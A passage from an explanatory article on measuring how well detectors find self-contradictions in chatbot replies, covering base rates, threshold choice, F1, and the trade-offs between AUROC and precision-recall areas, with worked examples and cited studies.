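Some participants had been told to goad the bots, which raised the 7.4% base rate by an amount Nie and colleagues don't report. The rate also varied between types of bot, from roughly 4% to 12%. If the best detector kept its recall and false-alarm rate from the raw conversations, its precision would be 14% on the most consistent type and 35% on the least consistent.

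Deliberately provoking a chatbot can raise the rate much further, to 37% of conversations in CDConv, even though each had only two bot replies. Zheng and colleagues found that both of their bots could "be easily goaded into making contradictions".

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) is a better guide to ordinary use, though an old one. Trained evaluators labelled the bots' behaviour turn by turn in 400 conversations between cooperative users and four chatbots, and found self-contradictions in about 5% of replies. At that rate, the best DECODE detector would have a precision of about 17% if it raised false alarms as often as it did in the raw conversations.

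Newer chatbots contradict themselves less often, but there seems to be no published rate for today's models in everyday use. The closest figure comes from *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026). Five annotators read 1,080 turns from meetings and debates, some real and some written by GPT-4.1. On average, an annotator marked six turns (0.6%) as contradicting the speaker's earlier statements or background description. At that rate, the DECODE detector's precision would be about 2%, with 44 wrong flags for each right one. If it kept the low false-alarm rate it had on the balanced set, precision would still be only 8%.

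The 0.6% figure is a rough guide because it mixes people's turns with a model's, and because the annotators barely agreed on which conversations contained more contradictions, with a rank correlation of 0.21 that could be due to chance. Many of the turns are also very short, averaging eight tokens in the business meetings. A chatbot's reply can run to several paragraphs and has many more chances to conflict with something, so an auditor who checks whole replies should expect a higher base rate than one who checks single sentences. VISTA's annotators found a similarly low share of contradicted claims, 0.9%, even in a sample that favoured contradictions.

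In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) used language models to simulate users and generated 38,400 dialogues with eight chatbots, partly because errors "become increasingly hard to find as chatbots improve". Their results can't be used to estimate a base rate for self-contradiction, because the label "incoherent" covers both self-contradictions and statements that don't follow from the conversation.

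The labelling standard also affects precision, because it changes the base rate. Sato and colleagues' contradiction rate was 9.6% when the label required at least two votes out of ten, and 1.6% when it required at least four. A detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate as on DECODE's raw conversations would have a precision of about 30% under the first standard and 6% under the second.

### Estimating precision for a real audit

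Rare contradictions make a natural test set expensive. At the rate Kamoi and colleagues found, an auditor would have to label about 18,000 turns to collect 100 contradictions. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) therefore gives a way to correct the precision from a test set that has too many positives. If the base rate is *b*ₜ in the test and *b* in use, and the test produced TP true positives and FP false positives:

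adjusted precision = (*b*/*b*ₜ) × TP / [(*b*/*b*ₜ) × TP + ((1 − *b*)/(1 − *b*ₜ)) × FP]

On DECODE's balanced human-bot set, the best detector had about 284 true positives and 19 false positives. Reweighting these counts to a contradiction rate of 1% gives a precision of (0.02 × 284) / (0.02 × 284 + 1.98 × 19), or about 13%.

Nineteen false positives are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The true rate on such replies could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, which would put the adjusted precision between about 9% and 20%. On the balanced set, the same range would change precision only between about 90% and 96%.

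The correction also assumes that the consistent replies in the test are like those in real conversations. For DECODE, it would have predicted a precision of 55%, but the measured precision was 24%. An auditor can avoid this problem with fairly little labelling by measuring the false-alarm rate on replies drawn at random from the conversations under audit. Nearly all of them will be consistent, so labelling 1,000 replies gives almost 1,000 cases for estimating that rate. Recall is much harder to measure this way, because 1,000 replies may include only a handful of contradictions.

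## How do precision, recall and F1 change with the threshold?

Lowering the threshold makes a detector flag more replies. Recall then rises or stays the same, precision usually falls, and F1 tends to climb to a peak before dropping. A published F1 therefore describes a detector at one threshold, and a detector that outscores another in published results might score lower than it if the threshold changes.

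### Two detectors and 100 replies

Suppose two detectors score the same 100 replies, five of which are contradictions. If we rank the replies from highest score to lowest, the contradictions are at ranks 1, 3, 4, 10 and 25 for detector A, and at ranks 1, 2, 8, 12 and 14 for detector B. Setting a threshold means choosing how far down the ranking to flag replies.

| Replies flagged | A: precision | A: recall | A: F1 | B: precision | B: recall | B: F1 |
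|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Top 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Top 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Top 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Top 14 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Top 25 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| All 100 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

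F1 is twice the number of contradictions found, divided by the number of flags plus the number of real contradictions. For A's top four, that is (2 × 3) / (4 + 5), or 0.67. Going from 10 flags to 25 finds A's last contradiction but adds 14 false alarms, so F1 falls from 0.53 to 0.33. Precision doesn't always fall when the threshold is lowered. A's rises from 0.50 at two flags to 0.75 at four because the replies at ranks 3 and 4 are both contradictions.

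A looks better with four or ten flags, and B looks better with two or fourteen. A paper that reported only one of these rows could make either detector look better, although their average precision, which uses the whole ranking, is almost the same.

Something similar may have happened with DECODE's raw conversations. Nie and colleagues trained one whole-history detector on DECODE alone and another on DECODE plus four NLI data sets. At the default threshold of 0.5, their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 25.45% and 25.14%. Their AUROCs were 73.40% and 80.47%, so the second detector was much better at ranking contradictions above consistent replies. A different threshold might have made that advantage visible in F1, though AUROC also rewards correct ordering among low-scoring replies, which no auditor would flag.

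### Why 0.5 is only a convention

A classifier with two outputs gives "contradiction" the higher probability when its score is above 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would be sensible if a missed contradiction were as bad as a false alarm and if the scores were *calibrated*, meaning that they matched real frequencies. For example, 80% of replies with a calibrated score of 0.8 are contradictions.

Precision offers a quick check of calibration. If scores are calibrated, at least half of the replies that score above 0.5 must be contradictions. In DECODE's raw conversations, only 24% of the replies the best detector flagged were contradictions, or perhaps 38% after allowing for missing labels, so its scores were too high.

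Balanced training data is one likely cause. A detector that learns from equal numbers of contradictory and consistent cases produces scores that suit a base rate of 50%. Suppose its scores are perfectly calibrated on such data, and an auditor then uses it where the base rate is *b*. If contradictions and consistent replies otherwise look the same as in training, Bayes' rule gives the real probability behind a score *s*:

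probability of a contradiction = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*))

| Score | Real probability at a base rate of 5% | Real probability at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 50% |

At a base rate of 1%, a reply has to score 0.99 before it is as likely as not to be a contradiction.

If the detector takes the highest score over all earlier statements, a threshold that works well on short chats will probably be too low for long ones.

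### The threshold that maximises F1

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when a detector's scores are calibrated, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the detector can reach. If a detector's highest possible F1 is 0.4, it should flag every reply with at least a 20% chance of being a contradiction.

The reason is easy to see from the shortcut for calculating F1. Suppose a detector has flagged *k* replies and found *T* of the *P* real contradictions:

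F1 = 2*T* / (*k* + *P*)

Flagging one more reply, with probability *p* of being a contradiction, adds 2*p* on average to the top of the F1 fraction and 1 to the bottom. A fraction rises only if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction itself, so F1 rises on average only if *p* is greater than half of its current value. To maximize F1, the auditor would keep moving down the list until the next reply no longer meets that condition.

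For example, Detector A's F1 is 0.67 after four flags, so further flags raise it only if more than a third of them are correct. The next six replies contain only one contradiction, so flagging all six lowers F1 to 0.53.

Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold for calibrated scores is never above 0.5. That threshold also depends on the rest of the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 0.1 should be flagged to maximise F1 if every other case in its batch has a lower probability. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the maximum F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is about 0.33, so the same case should not be flagged. An auditor who tuned the threshold separately for two chatbots could therefore flag a reply from one and clear a reply with the same score from the other.

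The rule applies to real probabilities, so using it on uncalibrated scores can give a badly wrong threshold. Suppose a detector trained on balanced data has a maximum F1 of 0.67 at a base rate of 5%. It should flag replies with a real probability above 0.33. That probability corresponds to a score of about 0.90 under the conversion formula, so a threshold of 0.33 on the raw score would flag far too many replies.

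### How the best threshold moves when events get rarer

This difference between scores and probabilities explains a result that seems to contradict the half-of-F1 rule. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) simulated a detector and made its target events rarer, from one in a hundred to one in a million. The threshold that maximised F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99. Under the rule it should fall, because F1 falls as events become rarer.

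Both are correct. The simulation made events rarer while keeping the score distributions of events and non-events the same, so a given score corresponded to a lower and lower real probability. Calculated directly from those two distributions, the best threshold rises from about 0.62 to 0.88, while the real probability of an event at that threshold falls from 30% to 3%. The published range is wider, probably because each simulated sample had only 20 events.

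Nikolopoulos found the same drift in data on 45,000 borrowers, 6.64% of whom had defaulted on a loan. Removing defaulters at random until only 42 remained, or 0.1% of the total, moved the F1-optimal threshold from as low as 0.16 to as high as 0.71. With so few defaulters, the best threshold also varied widely between random samples. A threshold tuned on conversations in which people goaded a chatbot would similarly be too low for ordinary conversations with it.

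### When F1 rises because a detector flags more

A detector that flags every reply has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate *b*, so its F1 is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). On a balanced test set that is 0.67, the same as detector A's best result in the 100-reply example. At a base rate of 5% it is only 0.095, so A's 0.67 is far above what flagging everything would achieve there. The best DECODE detector had an F1 of 0.36 on the raw conversations, where flagging every bot reply would have scored about 0.14 to 0.16, depending on how many utterances came from bots.

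Lipton and colleagues also proved that if a detector's scores carry no information, it gets its best F1 by flagging everything. They came across this when assigning subject tags to biomedical articles, with a separate threshold for each tag. The tag "Platypus" was very rare and their model could hardly predict it, so its F1-optimal threshold was 0.0002, and the system gave the tag to more than a third of the articles. An auditor who tunes a separate threshold for each type of contradiction could get the same result for a rare type.

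F1 can also improve just because a detector flags more readily. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with five language models that had to decide whether a student's maths answer was wrong. The models saw either the student's last message or the whole conversation. Seeing the whole conversation raised F1 for all five models on two data sets that contained only wrong answers, but lowered it for all five on a third, where three-quarters of the answers were right.

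With the whole conversation as context, the models labelled answers incorrect more often, whether or not the answers were wrong. On the mixed data, they flagged 56.5% of wrong answers and 55.6% of right ones when given only the last message, and 79.3% of wrong answers and 79.8% of right ones when given the whole conversation. On average, they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in either condition.

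Lee and colleagues used macro F1, which averages the F1 for "incorrect" with the F1 for the other labels, so it penalised the models for flagging right answers. The ordinary F1 for finding wrong answers, calculated from the average rates, would have risen from 0.35 to 0.38, even on the mixed data. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.40. The extra context had much the same effect as lowering a threshold, though the study didn't change one. An auditor who gives a language-model judge more of the conversation should check that the false-alarm rate hasn't risen along with recall.

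### Contradictions below the threshold

An auditor who checks only flagged replies can't tell how many contradictions a lower threshold would have found. In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for privacy policies that contradict themselves, for example by promising not to share data and later describing how the company shares it. A DeBERTa NLI model scored pairs of statements from 123 policies collected in 2026 and 115 from 2015. Pairs that scored at least 0.5 and were similar enough in meaning went to three language models, which decided by majority vote.

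Raising the NLI threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would have lost only 3 of the 32 confirmed contradictions in the newer policies and 3 of the 79 in the older ones. But the judges never saw pairs that scored below 0.5, so these counts exclude any contradictions among them. In an earlier pilot, 112 of the 126 contradictions that judges confirmed had NLI scores below the threshold, many of exactly 0. The pilot compared longer passages, which may have made the task harder for the NLI model, so the share missed could be lower for single statements. Even so, the NLI model may have discarded most of the contradictions before the judges saw them.

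High scores did not reliably indicate real contradictions either. The judges unanimously rejected 562 pairs that scored above 0.95, and they confirmed so few pairs overall that confirmed contradictions must have made up less than a fifth of the pairs above 0.95. If the scores had been calibrated, at least 95% of those pairs would have been real contradictions. The judges may have been too strict, however. In the pilot, they dismissed 57 of the 71 pairs that the NLI model had flagged, while a human reviewer thought 45 of the 71 were genuine contradictions.

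A later run showed that a cutoff can exclude many contradictions. Brackin also sent the judges pairs that the similarity filter had previously removed. In the older policies, the judges confirmed 12.8% of these pairs as contradictions, almost the same as the 13.7% they confirmed above the similarity cutoff. The share of newer policies with at least one confirmed contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3%. The NLI threshold stayed at 0.5, so these figures still omit contradictions that scored lower.

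### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on what the auditor will do with the flags. Suppose missing a contradiction is four times as bad as checking a false alarm. If a reply has probability *p* of being a contradiction, flagging it avoids an expected loss of 4*p* and adds an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so it is worth flagging when *p* is above 0.2. More generally, if a false alarm has loss *c* and a miss has loss *m*, the threshold on a calibrated score should be *c*/(*c* + *m*), which is 0.5 when the losses are equal.

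Maximising F1 also fixes how bad a miss is assumed to be relative to a false alarm, so the auditor doesn't get to choose. A threshold at half the maximum F1 makes sense if a miss is (2 − F1)/F1 times as bad as a false alarm, where F1 is the maximum. That is twice as bad when the maximum F1 is 0.67, and nine times as bad when it is 0.2. The worse the detector, the more false alarms the auditor accepts by maximising F1, which is rarely what an auditor with limited time wants.

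If time is the main constraint, the auditor can skip probabilities and check as many of the highest-scoring replies as time allows. An auditor with time for ten would find four contradictions using detector A and three using B. A threshold based on review capacity can be very different from one based on the costs of errors. For the credit data, Nikolopoulos arrived at a threshold of 0.46 when 3% of borrowers could be reviewed, and 0.01 when a missed default cost 20 times as much as a false alarm.

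Whatever the goal, the auditor should choose the threshold on one set of labelled conversations and measure performance on another. Detector A's F1 of 0.67 is the best of 100 thresholds tried on the same replies, so it is probably higher than the detector would get on new ones. Lipton and colleagues call this a "winner's curse" and show that F1 is especially prone to it when positives are rare. If the highest-scoring reply happens to be a positive, a very high threshold can look best even when the scores are random. At a base rate of 1%, this can happen with up to about 10,000 labelled replies.

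Tuning the threshold on separate data helps most when there is plenty of that data. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give probabilities for medical questions and compared the default threshold of 0.5 with one tuned on development data. With 7,505 development cases, tuning raised F1 from 0.23 to 0.25 for predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital, and from 0.32 to 0.36 for death within 90 days. For checking claims against clinical studies, with 316 development cases, F1 fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The published precision and recall imply that the tuned threshold missed two more of the 113 supported claims and raised one fewer false alarm. A difference of three cases could easily be chance, so this result shows only that tuning brought no clear benefit on that task.

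### Reporting the result

A report should give the threshold, how the auditor chose it, and precision and recall as well as F1. It should also include the number of real contradictions in the test, because an estimate based on only a few is imprecise. Detector A found three of five, a recall of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. This is a Clopper–Pearson interval, which suits small counts because it uses exact binomial probabilities. The best DECODE detector found 283 of 381 contradictions, a recall of 74%, with an interval of about 70% to 79%.

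These intervals are calculated as if every reply were independent, but replies from the same conversation often share a topic and the same mistakes. Randomly resampling whole conversations many times, and recalculating the measures each time, accounts for this and also gives an interval for F1. Neither method accounts for wrong labels. Brackin makes the same point about the privacy-policy figures, where the judges' errors probably matter more than sampling error.

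The auditor should also label some replies from below the threshold. If a random sample of 200 unflagged replies contains no contradictions, the rate among all unflagged replies could still be as high as 1.8%. In an audit with 9,000 unflagged replies, that would mean about 165 missed contradictions. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold can find more of them for the same effort, but the auditor then needs to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because many of the contradictions in Brackin's pilot scored exactly 0.

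## When is the area under the precision-recall curve the better summary?

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the better summary when an auditor compares detectors on the same replies and will read only the highest-scoring ones. It gives most weight to the top of the ranking, where false alarms waste the auditor's time. It is a poor way to compare results from data sets with different base rates, and it doesn't show what share of flags will be right at any given threshold.

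### The curve and its area

A precision-recall curve plots a detector's precision, on the vertical axis, against its recall, on the horizontal axis, at every threshold. As the threshold falls, the curve moves right and usually down. A perfect detector would keep a precision of 1 until it had found every contradiction.

The usual way to calculate the area is average precision. Going through the distinct scores from highest to lowest, let *P*ₖ and *R*ₖ be the precision and recall at the *k*th score, with *R*₀ = 0:

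average precision = sum of (*R*ₖ − *R*ₖ₋₁) × *P*ₖ

Going down a detector's ranked list of replies, recall rises only at each contradiction. If no two replies have the same score, average precision is therefore the mean of the precisions at the ranks where contradictions appear. The table gives these precisions for detectors A and B, which ranked the same 100 replies.

| Contradiction | A: rank | A: precision | B: rank | B: precision |
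|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Second | 3 | 0.667 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Third | 4 | 0.750 | 8 | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0.400 | 12 | 0.333 |
| Fifth | 25 | 0.200 | 14 | 0.357 |
| Average precision | | 0.603 | | 0.613 |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. The area under it (AUROC) is the share of pairs, each made of one contradiction and one consistent reply, in which the contradiction ranks higher. Five contradictions and 95 consistent replies make 475 pairs. A ranks the consistent reply higher in 28 of them and B in 22, so their AUROCs are 0.941 and 0.954.

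B has the larger area under both curves, but an auditor with time to review four replies would find three contradictions with A and two with B. At that point, A's F1 is 0.67 and B's is 0.44. Both areas depend on the whole ranking, so B benefits from placing its last contradiction at rank 14, compared with rank 25 for A. This makes no difference to an auditor who stops at four. To learn how a detector will perform in a particular audit, the auditor needs its precision and recall at the threshold or review budget that the audit will use.

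### What a random ranking would score

If a detector's scores are uninformative, the replies it ranks highest contain about the same share of contradictions as the rest. Precision is then close to that share, the base rate, at every level of recall, and so is the area under the curve. An average precision of 0.60 is therefore only a little better than chance on a balanced test set, but far better than chance when 5% of replies are contradictions. By contrast, a random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate.

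In small samples, random rankings score above the base rate on average. Baygin and colleagues give the simplest case in their guide to performance metrics. With one positive and one negative, the two possible rankings have average precisions of 1 and 0.5, so the mean is 0.75, although the base rate is 0.5. For five contradictions among 100 replies, the mean over all possible rankings is 0.09, nearly twice the base rate. An auditor with few contradictions should use the mean over all possible rankings as the baseline, or estimate it by shuffling the scores many times and averaging the results.

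Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, show how much the base rate alone can change average precision. They made two sets of cases, one with 100 positives and 100 negatives and the other with 100 positives and 1,900 negatives. The distribution of scores among positives was the same in both sets, as was the distribution among negatives. AUROC was 0.934 in both, but average precision was 0.918 when half of the cases were positive and 0.463 when 5% were. Average precision fell only because the additional negatives produced more false alarms.

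A reader who saw only the two average precisions might think they came from a good detector and a mediocre one. There is no simple way to correct for the difference in base rates. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a study of risk prediction, divides average precision by the base rate and calls the result an enrichment ratio. In the demonstration above, that ratio would be 1.8 for the balanced set and 9.3 for the other. But it still depends on the base rate, since a perfect detector would score 2 on the first set and 20 on the second.

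Subtracting the base rate does not make the two scores comparable. The results are close, at 0.418 and 0.413, but a perfect detector would get 0.5 and 0.95. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tried division, subtraction and a rescaling that sets chance to 0 and perfection to 1. None removed the effect of the base rate, because the size of that effect depends on the shape of each detector's curve.

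A better approach is to choose one base rate, recalculate the precision at every threshold from that base rate, the recall and the false-alarm rate, and then average as before. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) does this for base rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. Like any such correction, it assumes that the scores of contradictions have the same distribution at every base rate, and that the scores of consistent replies do too.

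At a base rate of 1%, the recalculated average precision is 0.36 for A and 0.46 for B, so B's lead grows from 0.01 to 0.10. Most of the change comes from one consistent reply that A ranks second. One false alarm among 95 consistent replies is a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which at this base rate cuts the precision at A's second contradiction from 0.67 to 0.28. An auditor would need many more consistent replies to estimate such low false-alarm rates reliably.

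### Does AUROC flatter detectors of rare events?

Critics of AUROC usually argue that it makes detectors of rare events look too good. Suppose a detector finds all 100 contradictions among 10,000 replies without a false alarm. If it also flagged 99 consistent replies, its false-alarm rate would rise only from 0% to 1%, but its precision would fall from 100% to about 50%. *When to consult precision-recall curves* (Cook and Ramadas, 2020) traces this argument to Davis and Goadrich (2006), who warned that ROC curves can give an "overly optimistic view" when one class is much larger than the other.

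Cook and Ramadas also reproduce an example from Davis and Goadrich in which the two measures disagree:

| | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.774 | 0.491 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.873 | 0.036 |

Classifier 1 ranks half of the positives above every negative but places some of the others much lower. Classifier 2 ranks all the positives in about the top 500 of 2,000 cases, mixed with many negatives. An auditor who can read only 100 replies should choose classifier 1, while one who must find every contradiction and can read 500 should choose classifier 2. The two areas disagree because they give weight to different parts of the ranking, so the disagreement doesn't show that either measure is wrong.

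Saito and Rehmsmeier are more concerned with how people read ROC plots. They argue that when positives are rare, a low false-alarm rate makes readers trust a detector's flags too much, whereas precision is the share of flags that are correct. That is a good reason to show a precision-recall curve in a report, but the area under the ROC curve can still rank detectors correctly even if readers misread the plot.

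Richardson and colleagues deny that AUROC is inflated. They simulated three detectors of different quality on 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Each detector's median AUROC was the same at every base rate, while its AUPRC changed drastically. In a related simulation, the same point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 when 10% of cases were positive and 0.39 when 1% were. They argue that no information is lost in the ROC curve, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from it. That is true, but the area alone is not enough to calculate precision.

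Their result also depends on how positives become rare. In the simulations, the scores of positives and negatives each kept the same distribution as positives became rarer. Cook and Ramadas instead simulated items that each have an underlying degree of risk and count as positive only if that risk exceeds a cut-off. Raising the cut-off makes positives rarer but also more extreme, so they are easier to recognise. With a correlation of 0.4 between score and risk, AUROC rose from 0.68 when half of the items were positive to 0.79 when 1% were, although the classifier had not changed.

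If a consistency audit requires four out of ten annotators, instead of two, to see a contradiction before counting it, the remaining contradictions will be rarer and probably clearer. That change alone could raise a detector's AUROC.

Consistent replies that are easy to identify can also raise AUROC. In *The area under the precision-recall curve as a performance metric*, Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019) studied models that predict where a species lives. Extending the map far beyond the species' range adds many places where its absence is easy to predict. In their simulations, this affected AUROC but not AUPRC.

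Adding 900 consistent replies to detector A's list, all with lower scores than any contradiction, raises its AUROC from 0.941 to 0.994 but leaves its average precision at 0.603. Average precision stays the same because it averages the precision at each contradiction, and the new replies all rank below the last one. A chatbot's opening messages could have this effect in an audit, since they have no earlier statement to contradict. An auditor who reports AUROC should leave them out.

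### How each measure weights mistakes

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove exactly how the two measures differ. For a ranking without ties, we can write their result in terms of FP, the number of consistent replies ranked above a given contradiction:

AUROC = 1 − mean of (FP / number of consistent replies)

average precision = 1 − mean of (FP / number of replies flagged so far)

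AUROC and average precision are both means over the contradictions, but they divide false alarms by different totals. A's second contradiction is at rank 3, with one consistent reply above it. AUROC divides this one false alarm by all 95 consistent replies, giving an error of about 0.01. Average precision divides it by the 3 replies flagged down to that rank, giving an error of 0.33. False alarms near the top of the ranking therefore affect average precision much more than AUROC, because few replies have been flagged by that point.

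A second theorem shows that swapping a contradiction with the consistent reply ranked immediately above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more when their scores are higher. For detector A, swapping ranks 2 and 3 adds 0.067 to average precision, while swapping ranks 24 and 25 adds 0.0017, a fortieth as much. Each swap adds 0.002 to AUROC.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on how people will use the detector, and that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and someone reviews the top-ranked candidates, for example to choose molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missed cases are the greater concern, or when nobody yet knows how the detector will be used.

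AUPRC suits most consistency audits, because checking a flag takes time and few auditors will read far down the list. AUROC is harder to defend as a neutral default, because giving every swap the same value is also a choice. It means that exchanging ranks 8,000 and 8,001 counts as much as exchanging ranks 1 and 2. An auditor worried about misses most needs to find the contradictions with low scores. AUROC gives these more weight than AUPRC does, but no more than it gives other contradictions.

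A third theorem matters when an audit pools replies from several chatbots. If positives are much rarer in one group of replies than in another, and the scores for the group where they are rarer are calibrated, the swap of two replies in the ranking that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be within the other group. In simulations where 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, choosing changes by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and one version of the procedure made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Choosing changes by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups.

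The effect was less clear in real data, where the groups' base rates were closer. But the bots in DECODE's raw conversations differed about threefold in how often they contradicted themselves, so an auditor who chooses a detector by its AUPRC on pooled replies may get one that suits the least consistent bots. Computing AUPRC separately for each bot would reveal this.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC the better measure for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

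Papers from 2026 still disagree about which measure to use. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats the warning that AUROC can mislead when classes are severely imbalanced. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, uses AUROC as its main threshold-free measure and AUPRC as a secondary one. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, consider AUPRC stable and informative, partly because its chance level closely follows the base rate. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas for tasks that limit the share of flags that can be false alarms, and instead measures the highest recall a detector can reach within that limit.

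Richardson and colleagues suggest a compromise called partial AUROC, which uses only the part of the ROC curve below a chosen false-alarm rate. It concentrates on high-scoring replies but, unlike AUPRC, doesn't change with the base rate. They set the limit at 10%. An auditor looking for rare contradictions would need a much lower limit, because at a base rate of 1%, a false-alarm rate of 10% means about ten false alarms for every contradiction in the data.

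### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to the way AUPRC averages precision. The area is an ordinary average, whereas F1 is a harmonic mean, so a detector can have a larger area than another but a lower expected F1. They propose rescaling both axes. With base rate *b*:

precision gain = (precision − *b*) / ((1 − *b*) × precision)

Recall gain uses the same formula with recall in place of precision. Both gains are 0 at the base rate and 1 at a perfect score. A precision of 0.5 therefore gives a precision gain of 0 on a balanced test set and 0.95 at a base rate of 5%. Flach and Kull prove that the area under the rescaled curve is directly related to an average of similarly rescaled F1 scores over a range of thresholds.

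In a comparison on 886 classification tasks, with 30 models for each, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) and the area under the precision-recall-gain curve gave different best models in 24% of tasks. AUPRC and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) gave different best models in 29%. The overall rankings were similar, with correlations of about 0.95, so the choice of measure matters mainly when the leading models are close.

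In one task, logistic regression had a higher AUPRC than AdaBoost, another learning method (0.773 against 0.724), but a lower gain area (0.687 against 0.714). AdaBoost did badly at the very top of its ranking, and the gain area leaves out the part of the curve where recall is below the base rate. An auditor with time to check only a few replies might reasonably prefer the AUPRC order.

The gain area has another drawback when contradictions are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a recall of 20% already corresponds to a recall gain of 0.96, so nearly all the area depends on how well the detector finds the first fifth of the contradictions. Detectors A and B both have gain areas of about 0.99. The gain area also still changes with the base rate, because recall gain depends on it. Precision gain does not, since it equals 1 minus the ratio of the false-alarm rate to recall.

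### Ties, interpolation and judges that return only labels

Many detectors give several replies the same score, as often happens when a language-model judge gives round numbers or a rule sets NLI scores to zero. Suppose a detector gives ten replies its top score, and one of them is the only contradiction in the data. A threshold can't separate these replies, so precision and average precision are both 0.1. A program that ignored the tie and happened to list the contradiction first would report an average precision of 1.0.

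Missing scores cause a related problem. If an NLI filter discards some replies before a judge scores them, leaving those replies out of the calculation would hide any contradictions among them. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe giving all cases with missing scores the same default value. In an audit, this value should be lower than every real score, so that the contradictions the filter discarded still count against recall.

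Software can also miscalculate the area by drawing straight lines between points on the precision-recall curve. Consider a judge that answers only yes or no and finds 8 of the 10 contradictions among 1,000 replies, with 10 false alarms. Its precision is 8/18, or 44%. The only other threshold flags everything, for a precision of 1%. To find 9 contradictions, an auditor could accept the judge's flags and add a random half of the remaining replies. That would bring the false alarms to 500 and precision to 9/509, or 1.8%. A straight line between the two points would put precision at about 23%.

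The average precision for this judge is 0.8 × 0.444 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.36. Joining the points with straight lines, and starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall as some software does, gives an area of 0.62. Neither number is a good measure of how well the judge ranks replies, since it hasn't ranked them. Its AUROC, 0.895, is the average of its recall and the share of consistent replies it leaves unflagged. Precision and recall describe such a judge better than the area under either curve.

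Comparing a yes-or-no judge with a graded NLI detector by AUPRC can also be unfair to the judge. Baygin and colleagues showed the effect of coarse scores by rounding a detector's scores to seven values. Average precision fell from 0.354 to 0.230, while the area computed by joining the points with straight lines rose from 0.353 to 0.412. It is fairer to set the NLI threshold so that the detector flags as many replies as the judge does, then count the contradictions each one finds.

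### When there are few contradictions

Both areas are unreliable when the data contain few contradictions. If B's second contradiction swapped places with the reply below it, moving from rank 2 to rank 3, B's average precision would fall from 0.613 to 0.546, below A's 0.603. B's AUROC would fall only from 0.954 to 0.952, still higher than A's.

AUROC can also be misleading because chance alone can raise it when one class is rare. Hermary and colleagues gave cases random scores 100 times at each of many base rates. When one class was very rare, the runs that beat the expected AUROC of 0.5 did so by up to about 0.25 on average, so a useless detector could easily score 0.75. A single positive would produce a deviation that large, because a random ranking is equally likely to place it anywhere. With five contradictions among 100 replies, the AUROC of a random ranking still has a standard deviation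 of 0.13.

Resampling whole conversations gives an interval for either area, as it does for F1. To compare two detectors, the auditor should calculate both areas on each resample and use the interval for the difference between them. This is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because detectors tend to make mistakes on the same conversations. But with only five contradictions, the resamples repeat the same five cases, and the interval may be too narrow.

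### Choosing a measure for an audit

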